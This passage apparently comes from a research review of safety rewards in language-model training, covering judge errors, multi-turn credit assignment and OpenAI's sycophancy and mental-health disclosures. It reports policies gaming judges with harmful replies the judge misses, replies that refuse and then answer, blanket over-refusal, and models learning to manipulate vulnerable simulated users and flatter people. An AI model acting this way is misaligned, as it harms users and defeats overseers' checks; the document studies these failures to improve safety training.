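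Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed divergence, p is the chance that a reply in the data is relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread in true quality. With 300,000 comparisons and an invented p of 1%, the logarithm is 8.7, so a divergence above 8.7 can't raise the bound further. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the bound by only 24%. The derivation assumes that reply quality is normally distributed, but the general form also worked well as a fit to experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

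These studies track average quality, and severe harm can be too rare to affect an average much. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also cautions that a reward model's accuracy on fixed tests may not match its performance in reinforcement learning.

### Counting the harm that a judge passes

Lee and colleagues designed their experiments to track harmful replies that the judge, Jev, passes as safe. Jev gives each reply a probability p of being harmful, and its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. They chose a confidence threshold of 0.93 before training, so a confident miss is a harmful reply to which Jev gives a harm probability of 7% or less. The threshold matters because developers often send only a judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger, more expensive judge, so confident misses never reach the second judge.

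Before training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on human-labelled replies from WildGuardTest. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful replies and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A policy trained against Jev could therefore score well by writing the kinds of harmful replies that Jev passes.

During training, two other models checked the policy's replies without affecting the reward. Qwen3Guard was the main reference judge, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was the other. Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 and calculated two quantities from the replies to harmful prompts:

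share = confident misses / harmful replies

amount = confident misses / all replies

The share can rise while the amount falls. These are the results for four runs on Llama, with Qwen3Guard deciding which replies were harmful:

| Reward | Harmful replies | Share confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
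| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

In the second run with the probability reward, the amount of harmful text that Jev confidently passed fell by a quarter, while other harmful text fell by more than three quarters. The kind Jev misses therefore made up a larger share of the harm that remained. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. The amount of harmful text that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Measured with gpt-oss, it fell in 10 of the 11.

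The yes/no reward used the same judge and gave a reply 1 if its harm probability was below 50%, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, which Lee and colleagues call escape. Attack success on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% in both runs, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

### Why rounding the score matters

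Rounding the harm probability to yes or no leaves far more groups in which all eight rewards are equal, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Suppose seven of eight replies are refusals with a harm probability of 1%, and the eighth is a harmful reply to which Jev gives a harm probability of 6%. The yes/no reward is 1 for all eight. The probability reward is 0.99 for each refusal and 0.94 for the harmful reply. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about +0.4 for each refusal and −2.6 for the harmful reply, so training discourages the harmful reply even though Jev rates it as very likely safe.

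A harmless but informative reply with a probability of 6% would get the same treatment, which may be one reason the probability reward also made the models less helpful.

Lee and colleagues add that the yes/no rewards varied more within the groups that did carry a signal, with a standard deviation of 0.41 compared with 0.06. They call this signal oversized, but their version of GRPO divides by that same standard deviation, so the larger spread shouldn't by itself produce larger updates.

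The increase under the yes/no reward may be limited to a few subjects. When Lee and colleagues split the prompts by topic after training, the increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where the amount rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points. It rose by just over one point on the other prompts. The split relied on about 200 health prompts in the later part of each run, and gpt-oss's grades showed no significant change on them. Lee and colleagues didn't try the yes/no reward on Qwen, so it isn't clear how general the effect is.

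### Replies that refuse and then answer

Keeping the probability doesn't always prevent escape. Lee and colleagues trained Llama twice with the classifier WildGuard in place of Jev. The share of replies that were harmful but confidently passed as safe stayed near 0.2% when Qwen3Guard judged harm. When gpt-oss judged it, the share rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other.

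Most of the replies behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Feng and colleagues had shown that adding a refusal sentence often changes WildGuard's verdict, and here the policy learned a similar trick on its own. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe, which explains why the two reference judges disagreed. The problem wasn't visible in the HarmBench results either, where attack success fell to 4.0% and 6.3%. There was some warning in the StrongREJECT harm scores, which ended higher than the untrained model's. Nobody checked the WildGuard replies by hand, so the size of the increase depends on whether gpt-oss judged them correctly.

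### What people made of the misses

Two annotators read 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Of the 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful". Qwen3Guard may therefore have overstated the amount of missed harm seven- to ninefold. The direction of change it measured could still be right if it overstated harm about as much early in training as late, but the audit covered only late replies and can't confirm this.

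The two annotators often disagreed (their kappa was 0.21), and one designated annotator's label usually settled a disagreement. Ten of the confidently passed replies ended up labelled harmful, but the two annotators never both called the same one harmful.

Lee and colleagues then gave these ten replies to stronger judges. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one, and both flagged the same one. Stronger models may share Jev's weakness, or some of the ten replies may not have been harmful. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the annotators couldn't agree about these replies.

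The training runs were also limited in that they used small models, usually with two seeds per reward, and scored only single replies. Results could change sharply within a run. In one Llama run with the probability reward, HarmBench attack success was 3.3% after 100 steps, 1.3% after 200 and 15.3% after 300. Stopping a run at a different step could therefore have made the same reward look much better or worse.

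### Refusal as the opposite exploit

A policy can also earn a high safety score by refusing harmless requests. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward that makes this easy to see. Their models answered questions about images, and the reward depended mainly on whether the model refused:

| Type of prompt | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
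| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Let q be the probability that a prompt is risky, as far as the policy can tell. The average rewards are

refusing: 3q − 1.5(1 − q) = 4.5q − 1.5

answering: −3q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.5 − 4.5q

Refusing earns more when 9q > 3, which means when q is above one third. In the training set, 234 of 649 prompts were risky, or 36%, so a policy that couldn't tell risky prompts from the others would do best by refusing every prompt. It would earn 0.12 on average, while a policy that always told them apart would earn 2.04.

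A small length penalty of 0.01 per word makes refusal even more attractive. If an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes 10, refusing earns more when q is above 23%. In a version of the experiment with ambiguous prompts, Yao and colleagues gave +2 for refusing those prompts and +0.5 for answering them, so refusing always earned more.

A larger model from the same family as the policies, Qwen3-VL, judged whether each reply was an instance of hacking, which included unnecessary refusals, stock phrases and answers that ignored the question. These are the shares of replies that it labelled as hacking, without the ambiguous prompts:

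| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the decision to refuse or answer | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With credit for matching a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With a keyword check on the image as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The column headings give the policy's size in billions of parameters. Larger models still failed, but less often. On 54.9% of prompts, the judge scored the reply from the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the simplest reward lower than the same model's reply before reinforcement learning.

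Rewarding words that also appear in a reference answer helped at every size. Yao and colleagues also changed the scores for refusing and answering, but that change alone would move the break-even point only from 33% to 36%. The improvement probably came from the word matching, because a stock refusal shares few words with a useful answer to a benign question.

The keyword check rewarded replies for mentioning things in the image and penalized words found in neither the image description nor the reference answer. It raised the failure rate at all four model sizes, perhaps because a model can list objects without using them to answer. The increases are small, about seven replies out of 320 for the smallest model. In a separate task about charts, a check by a vision-language model lowered the failure rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check explains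 the different results, but the task also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reliability. All the hacking rates come from one model's labels, and no human verified them.

Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness term on benign and general prompts to try to prevent the loss of usefulness. Without it, Llama's typical answer to a general instruction shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other, and a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's only 23% and 34% of the time. With the term, the preference rates were 59% and 53%, and attack success on HarmBench fell to 1.7% and 3.3%.

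The helpfulness term did less for borderline requests. Llama refused 29% of OR-Bench-Hard requests before training, and 43% and 23% after training with the term. Qwen refused 18% before, and 70% and 27% after. Rewarding good answers to ordinary questions evidently doesn't ensure that a policy answers questions that merely sound dangerous.

### When the score comes from users

A score based on users' approval has different weaknesses, because the policy can influence the users who provide it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model played a therapist in one setting, discussed politics in another, and in a third advised people who were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying cigarettes.

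At first, every simulated user of the therapy chatbot approved when it encouraged them to do something harmful. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging violence, theft and drug use, although the safety-trained model it started from rarely did so.

In a more realistic version, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the others appropriate advice. If each approved reply earns 1 and any other earns 0, giving everyone good advice averages 0.98, and adapting to each user averages 1. Adapting raises the overall average by only 0.02, but it raises the reward in a conversation with a susceptible user from 0 to 1. Williams and colleagues report that the result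 held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

This targeting made the harm hard to find. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on public tests of flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but improved the test scores.

Another remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In a fourth setting, where ticket bookings had failed, the filter stopped the model from claiming they had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

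Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and again saw large increases in harmful behaviour. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about whether an answer was correct. That study supports the general mechanism but not the targeting of vulnerable users, which Williams and colleagues showed only in simulations. Their simulated users were language models prompted to reward certain behaviour, so the experiments can't show how often real users would do the same.

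### Extra judges and human audits

Aouad and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier research: combining several reward models and scoring uncertain replies pessimistically. For safety, a developer could use the highest harm probability from several judges. This helps only where the judges make different mistakes. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If the judges' errors were independent, Llama Guard would have missed only about three of those 30. Taking the highest probability also makes false alarms more likely, which encourages over-refusal.

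Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge has a similar drawback. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the stronger judge. In the human audit, it caught 7 of the 9 harmful replies among those Jev was unsure about, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. The Llama policies trained this way refused 50% and 39% of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 26% and 16% for Jev alone, with no clear gain in safety. Sending more replies to the stronger judge doesn't help much either. In the offline test, raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 would have cut the share of harmful replies that Jev confidently missed to 1.9%, but 63% of all replies would then have needed the stronger judge.

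Extra judges seem more useful outside the reward, as a check on the training. In the WildGuard runs, Qwen3Guard's verdicts alone would have shown no problem, and their disagreement with gpt-oss's verdicts revealed the replies that refuse and then answer. If gpt-oss had been part of the reward, the policy could have learned to exploit its errors too, so its verdicts would have been weaker evidence. A disagreement between reference judges doesn't show which is right, but developers can use it to choose which replies people should read.

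People also need to read some replies that every judge passed. For two of the ten audited misses, Jev and Qwen3Guard had both called the reply safe, so comparing their verdicts would not have found these misses. Such misses are rare, so finding them by random sampling means reading many replies. Lee and colleagues saved effort by oversampling the replies on which the judges disagreed or were unsure. Applying the same sampling to the start of training and to the yes/no runs would have tested their main comparison directly. However, their two annotators agreed so little that a convincing answer would have required more annotators.

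## Training experiments: safety rewards over many turns

Most of the experiments so far scored one reply at a time. When an episode covers a whole conversation, a developer has to decide which replies to score and which replies each score should be used to train. For example, a score for the last reply can be used to train only that reply, or every earlier reply as well.

Suppose that two conversations about cleaning products contain three replies each, and that a judge gives a harmless reply 1 and a harmful one 0. The harmful reply comes last in conversation A and in the middle of conversation B. Without a discount, four possible designs would give the replies this credit:

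| Design | Conversation A (scores 1, 1, 0) | Conversation B (scores 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply gets its own score | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Only the last reply gets a score | none, none, 0 | none, none, 1 |
| Every reply gets the last reply's score | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Each reply gets its own score plus all later ones | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1 |

Scoring each reply separately teaches the policy to avoid harmful text in the current reply, regardless of what that reply leads to. Scoring only the last reply teaches it to be safe at the end, so conversation B gets the full score despite its harmful middle reply. Giving every reply the last reply's score can discourage an opening that leads to harm, but it also rewards the harmful reply in B. Adding each reply's score to the scores of later replies gives the middle replies in A and B equal credit, because the one in B is harmful and the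 one in A comes just before a harmful reply. That is fair if A's middle reply helped cause the harm, but unfair if the user would have got the same answer anyway. Training can only distinguish these cases by comparing many conversations.

### Passing the final score back

A user can split a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks dangerous by itself. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue against training only on the last reply of such conversations, because harm accumulates over a conversation and because a policy trained this way will face a different mix of situations in use than it did in training.

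Their method judges an earlier reply by how the conversation ends. Take two possible replies, a and b, to the same message, and let the conversation continue from each. Write R(a) and R(b) for a reward model's scores of the two finished conversations, and P for the probability that the policy gives a reply. Training then moves the policy towards

(1/η) × [ln(new P(a) / old P(a)) − ln(new P(b) / old P(b))] = R(a) − R(b)

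where η sets how far the policy moves. With η = 1 and final scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the odds of writing a instead of b rise by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. The two replies could look equally harmless, since only the endings count. The equation contains no discount, so γ is in effect 1.

How a single conversation ends is a noisy measure of how good an early reply was. Guo and colleagues also build their pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations, so some of the difference between two endings may be due to luck.

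In one experiment, an attacking model and a target model trained against each other for three rounds, in conversations of up to five turns. The final attacker succeeded 74.5% of the time against the original Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, and 23.5% of the time against the trained version. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the rate fell from 50.5% to 24.0%. The success rates of two attack methods from other researchers also fell against Zephyr, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. The effect on over-refusal is unclear because the paper's benchmark scores show Zephyr's unnecessary refusals on XSTest falling from 28.3% to 23.1%, but its text reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal.

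These results don't show that looking ahead caused the improvement. The paper directly compares its method with last-reply training only on token use, not on safety, and its method used about 20% more tokens. In the first iteration, the researchers also started from harmful replies and rewrote them with a safety prompt, so much of the training corrected replies that were already harmful rather than the harmless-looking ones that came before.

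### Giving unstable turns more weight

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, score every reply but weight the turns unequally. Their models discuss images with a user. The policy produces eight versions of each conversation, and a larger model scores every reply for helpfulness, h, and safety, s. For each turn, the method calculates

U = variance of the eight safety scores × e^(−average safety score)

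weight = e^U / (sum of e^U over all turns)

and the reward for a conversation is the weighted sum of 0.1h + s over its turns. A turn gets extra weight when some of the eight replies are safe and others aren't, especially if the average is low. There is no discount, and a turn's position has no effect on its weight.

The strength of the weighting depends on the scale of the scores. In a four-turn conversation, equal weights would be 25% each. If safety scores run from 0 to 1, no turn can get more than about 28% of the weight. If they run from 0 to 10, a turn with one reply at 10 and seven at 0 would get 88% if the scores at the other turns didn't vary.

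The formula doesn't penalize turns where the policy is consistently unsafe, although Zhu and colleagues say it does. If all eight replies are equally unsafe, the variance is 0, so U is 0, and the turn gets the same weight as one where all eight are perfectly safe.

They compared three ways of combining the turns on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images. The win rates come from using GPT-4o to compare each trained model with the original. Attacks on the original model succeeded 48.9% of the time.

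| Combination of turns | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27.4% | 53.5% | 29.5% |
| Lowest safety score | 52.0% | 52.6% | 10.4% |
| Variance weights | 63.2% | 58.2% | 28.1% |

The variance weights hardly changed attack success compared with equal weights. They mainly improved helpfulness, which is odd for a method designed to detect unstable safety. Using the lowest safety score reduced attack success far more, and is much like the worst-turn cost in the theory of long conversations. Zhu and colleagues prefer their own method because it balances the goals better, but a developer who worries about a single severe reply might choose the lowest score.

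The helpfulness figures may also be largely due to chance, since there is only one result per setting and the results of a related experiment were erratic. In that experiment, the helpfulness win rate was 20.8% with no weight on helpfulness, 63.2% with a weight of 0.1, and 26.7% with a weight of 1. In an earlier stage of the method, the policy also learns from about 500 examples of how to refuse or redirect a request, so the turn weights account for only part of the improvement over the original model.

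### Scoring only the last reply

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards only the last reply. At every turn, the policy first writes a line about what the user seems to want, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply. The design draws on earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A reply that opens helpfully tends to continue that way, so the label puts an explicit decision near the start.

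The researchers tried two rewards. In the first, an external judge reads the conversation and gives the last reply 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary conversation, the reply must also be helpful to get a 1. The second reward checks whether the last label is "refuse" in conversations built from harmful requests and "comply" in ordinary ones. It needs no judge because the researchers already know which conversations are which. Each conversation gets a single reward at the end, with no discount.

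GPT-5-mini judged the results on five sets of multi-turn attacks, one of them written by people.

| Model and training | Average safety | Safety on human-written attacks | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, external judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, label check | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
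| Qwen3-8B, external judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, label check | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |

Without training, the instructions to write a label did little to make Llama safer. Untrained Llama averaged 60.5% safety with the prompt for the external judge, so nearly all of the rise to 92.9% came from training. Over-refusal also rose, by 29 refusals among 250 safe prompts on XSTest and from 30.0% to 50.0% on a second test, XSB. Half of the training conversations were harmless, but they were ordinary chats, which probably taught the policy little about safe requests that sound dangerous.

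Ma and colleagues also trained both models on the same data with the method from *MTSA*. Average safety was 69.2% for Llama and 84.8% for Qwen, lower than with either of their own rewards. But on the human-written attacks, Qwen scored higher with the *MTSA* method (70.9%) than with the external judge (63.1%).

This comparison can't show whether a final-turn reward is better than passing a later score back, because the new method also adds the label. The label seems to matter a great deal. When Ma and colleagues removed it from the Llama model and kept the same reward and data, the model was less safe against human-written attacks than the original model, so a final-turn reward was evidently not enough by itself.

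### Two ways to earn the reward cheaply

In a harmful conversation, the label check would give full marks to a policy that wrote "refuse" and then stopped. An empty reply contains no harmful text, but it leaves the user with no explanation or alternative. Ma and colleagues prevent this by giving a reward of 0 whenever the last reply is empty. They say the reward would otherwise allow empty replies, but don't report how often a policy wrote one.

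Ma and colleagues' fix is minimal, since a single word after the label would satisfy it. The check also ignores what the reply says, so a policy could in principle output the label "refuse" and then answer the request, much like the replies that fooled WildGuard in single-turn training. There is some evidence that this didn't happen. When Ma and colleagues inserted the label "refuse" by hand, even the untrained models always wrote a safe reply. The judges in the final tests, who saw the reply without the label, also found the trained policies much safer.

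The other exploit involved length, and the paper says the policy did learn it. With one token budget for the entire conversation, the policy wrote longer and longer replies to the easy early messages until no tokens remained for the difficult ones, so the last reply was incomplete or missing. A judge that looks for harmful content would probably find none, which may be why the strategy earned reward. Ma and colleagues don't say how common it became.

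They responded by limiting each reply to 2,048 tokens. But a conversation could contain seven replies, and six replies at the limit would use up its entire budget of 12,288 tokens. The limit therefore makes the exploit harder but doesn't rule it out in the longest conversations.

According to the paper, training changed only the last reply, so it is also puzzling that the policy learned to lengthen early ones. The implementation notes describe the tokens that the policy writes at each turn as trainable, which would explain it. If training did target only the last reply, the early ones could only have grown longer as a side effect, because the same weights produce every reply.

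### The argument over earlier turns

Ma and colleagues ignore earlier turns because, in the attacks they study, the early messages are innocuous and the harmful request comes at the end. They argue that if training scored every turn, easy turns would dominate the reward and the policy would learn to be safe only on those turns.

Suppose a conversation has seven replies and the first six are always safe. GRPO compares conversations within a group, so six constant scores make no difference, even though averaging over turns dilutes the score of a harmful last reply. But if the judge wrongly marks each safe reply as harmful 5% of the time, the six replies together add slightly more variance to the total than a last reply that is harmful half the time. Much of the policy's feedback then comes from the judge's errors on safe replies.

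An experiment with Llama offers some support. When Ma and colleagues spread the final reward over the individual turns, the policy became less safe and refused less. But they only redistributed the final reward and didn't test one that judges each reply on its own content.

A reward for only the last reply can miss harm earlier in the conversation. A model may give a dangerous reply in the middle and end with a polite refusal, or harm may build up gradually over several replies. Results in *MTSA* suggest that the first pattern is common in at least some attacks. When Guo and colleagues ran their attacker for eight rounds, its average toxicity score rose from 2.56 in the first round to 3.49 in the third, then fell to 2.15 in the eighth, so a reward for the eighth reply alone would have missed the most toxic replies.

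The tests in *SHALLOWDEFEND* can't show how much this matters, because they also score each conversation only on its final reply. A policy that wrote something harmful at turn 3 and refused at turn 7 would count as safe in both training and testing.

The simulated users also limit what the policy could learn from earlier turns. Ma and colleagues wrote the user's messages in advance and replayed them regardless of what the policy said. An early reply could affect the policy's later replies, which had it as context, but it could not change what the user asked next. Rewarding an early reply that prevents trouble later is therefore less useful with such users. In *MTSA*, by contrast, the attacker responds to what the target model writes, as a real user would.

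A developer could accept the point about easy turns and still score the whole conversation, for example by using the lowest safety score of any reply. But false alarms would then do more harm, because a judge with the same 5% error rate per reply would wrongly flag at least one reply in 30% of harmless seven-turn conversations.

### Discounts in other multi-turn training

None of the three safety methods discounts later turns. Training for other tasks does, and the results depend on the task and the setting.

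Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in up to three turns, running code between turns. The method, GTPO, gives each turn its own reward plus the discounted rewards of later turns. With four discount factors, the model solved these shares of two sets of problems:

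| γ per turn | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.6% | 20.2% |
| 0.7 | 72.8% | 17.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 21.3% |
| 1 | 72.2% | 20.2% |

Ding and colleagues recommend γ = 0.9, which had the best average. But 0.7 did best on one set and worst on the other, and the differences between 0.9 and 1 are small. The comparison may be confounded too, because the scores for γ = 1 are identical to those of a run that also lacked partial credit for wrong answers, another part of the method. Among runs without partial credit, the one with discounting did slightly worse on average, at 45.3% compared with 46.2% for the one without.

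In emotional support, the effect of a reply may appear only several turns later. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) track how far a simulated user is from a state in which the conversation has met the user's emotional needs. The reward for a reply is how much that distance shrinks. Each reply gets credit for both its immediate reward and the discounted sum of its own and later rewards, where the discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1.

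The choice of γ could affect whether training favours brief comfort. Suppose a reassuring reply reduces the distance from 10 to 4, but after the next turn the user feels as bad as before, so the distance returns to 10. The rewards are +6 and −6. With γ = 1, they add up to 0, the same as if the user's state had never changed. With γ = 0.9, the reassuring reply has a return of 6 − 5.4 = +0.6, so training favours it.

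Finer credit helped in this setting. GRPO, with one score for the whole conversation, raised the support score of Qwen3-32B from 68.9 to 73.6, while Zhang and colleagues' method raised it to 84.2, averaged over three runs. By contrast, safety fell when Ma and colleagues spread a final reward over the turns. The two results are compatible because support can improve at every turn, whereas the important decision in a scripted attack comes at the end. The support scores also come from model judges and simulated users, and measure empathy rather than harm.

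None of these five papers reports a controlled experiment that varies the discount factor, γ, and measures harm at each turn. Such an experiment would train the same model several times at each value of γ, with simulated users who respond to its replies, and then have people label every reply in new conversations. A lower γ gives later turns less weight in training, so it should shift harm towards those turns. If people labelled only the last reply, they couldn't distinguish that shift from a rise in harm throughout the conversation.

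## What deployed chatbots have shown

Deployed chatbots have real users, some of whom talk to them for months, whereas training experiments usually simulate users. But researchers know the reward in their own experiments, while chatbot developers seldom describe theirs. OpenAI partly described its reward in 2025, after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

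OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was far too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

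OpenAI had given a shorter explanation a few days earlier in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

According to the longer account, OpenAI's reward combines signals about whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with its Model Spec, the written rules for its models. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

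A weighted sum can easily behave this way. OpenAI's accounts give no weights, so these scores are invented:

| Reply | Primary signal | User approval | Reward, 20% on approval | Reward, 40% on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

If two changes each move a fifth of the weight to approval, the frank reply still gets the higher reward when a developer tests either change alone, but not when the developer combines them.

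OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy for several reasons. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model against the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward.

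Afterwards the company said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them exactly. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new models early. It didn't say whether thumbs ratings would remain part of the reward.

OpenAI knew from its own records what the update contained and observed that the new version was more sycophantic than the old one, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the change. OpenAI inferred that the reward signals were responsible, but it called this an early assessment and hedged it with "we believe" and "likely". Repeating the training with only the thumbs signal removed would test the explanation directly, but OpenAI reported no such run. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, omits most of this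 caution.

The inference is still plausible, since Williams and colleagues produced harmful flattery by training on simulated approval. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the model had learned to fool a safety judge. The reward apparently gave too much weight to something users like that isn't always good for them.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports their allegations that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months, advised him on how to proceed and offered to help with a note. Even if a court accepted all of these claims, they wouldn't show which part of the training was at fault.

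OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025. The post refers to recent cases without naming any. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks the rules after many messages. OpenAI also said that the classifiers meant to block harmful replies sometimes underestimated their severity.

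OpenAI's statement gives no figures for long conversations, and its hotline example could happen without any degradation in safety training. Even if the chance of a harmful reply is the same at every turn, a long conversation is more likely than a short one to contain a harmful reply. To show that safety training degrades, OpenAI would have to show that each reply becomes more likely to be harmful as the conversation goes on.

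### The figures from October 2025

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often an updated version of GPT-5 gave undesired replies, meaning replies that don't fully comply with OpenAI's guides to sensitive conversations.

| Subject | Weekly users with possible signs | Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Compliant replies on a hard test |
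|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

At the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI had reported in April, 0.15% would be 750,000 people a week.

The percentages for real traffic depend on finding the relevant conversations, which is hard because they are rare. About one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught all of these and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other messages, it would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

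OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded the hard tests. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The improvements may not either, because a new model that was no safer overall, but had different weaknesses, would probably also do better on a test made from the old model's failures. OpenAI also used its guides both to teach the model and to measure it, so a mistake in a guide could affect both.

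The clinicians provide a more independent check, and they found smaller improvements. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two measures compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The older baseline should have made the clinicians' figure larger, because OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would bring the total to about 74%, but the clinicians found 39%. They rated especially difficult conversations, which may explain much of the difference.

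The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. If they had called half the replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. A reward based on one clinician's ratings would therefore often conflict with another's.

OpenAI also tested long conversations that it chose because models were likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability", and said that safety held up better over long conversations in the October version than in the earlier one, which gives some support to the August statement. If the 95% is the share of safe replies, a conversation with twenty replies could still easily contain a failure, but if it is the share of safe conversations, fewer than one conversation in twenty would contain one.

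### Tests that grade every reply

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company's offline tests for sensitive subjects were typically very long conversations that already contained undesired replies from older models. Such a test shows whether a model can recover from those replies, but not whether it would have produced them itself.

The test results also differed from early measurements on real users. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on the mental health test, down from 0.944 for the October version of GPT-5. Among real users it seemed slightly better than the October version, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in that result.

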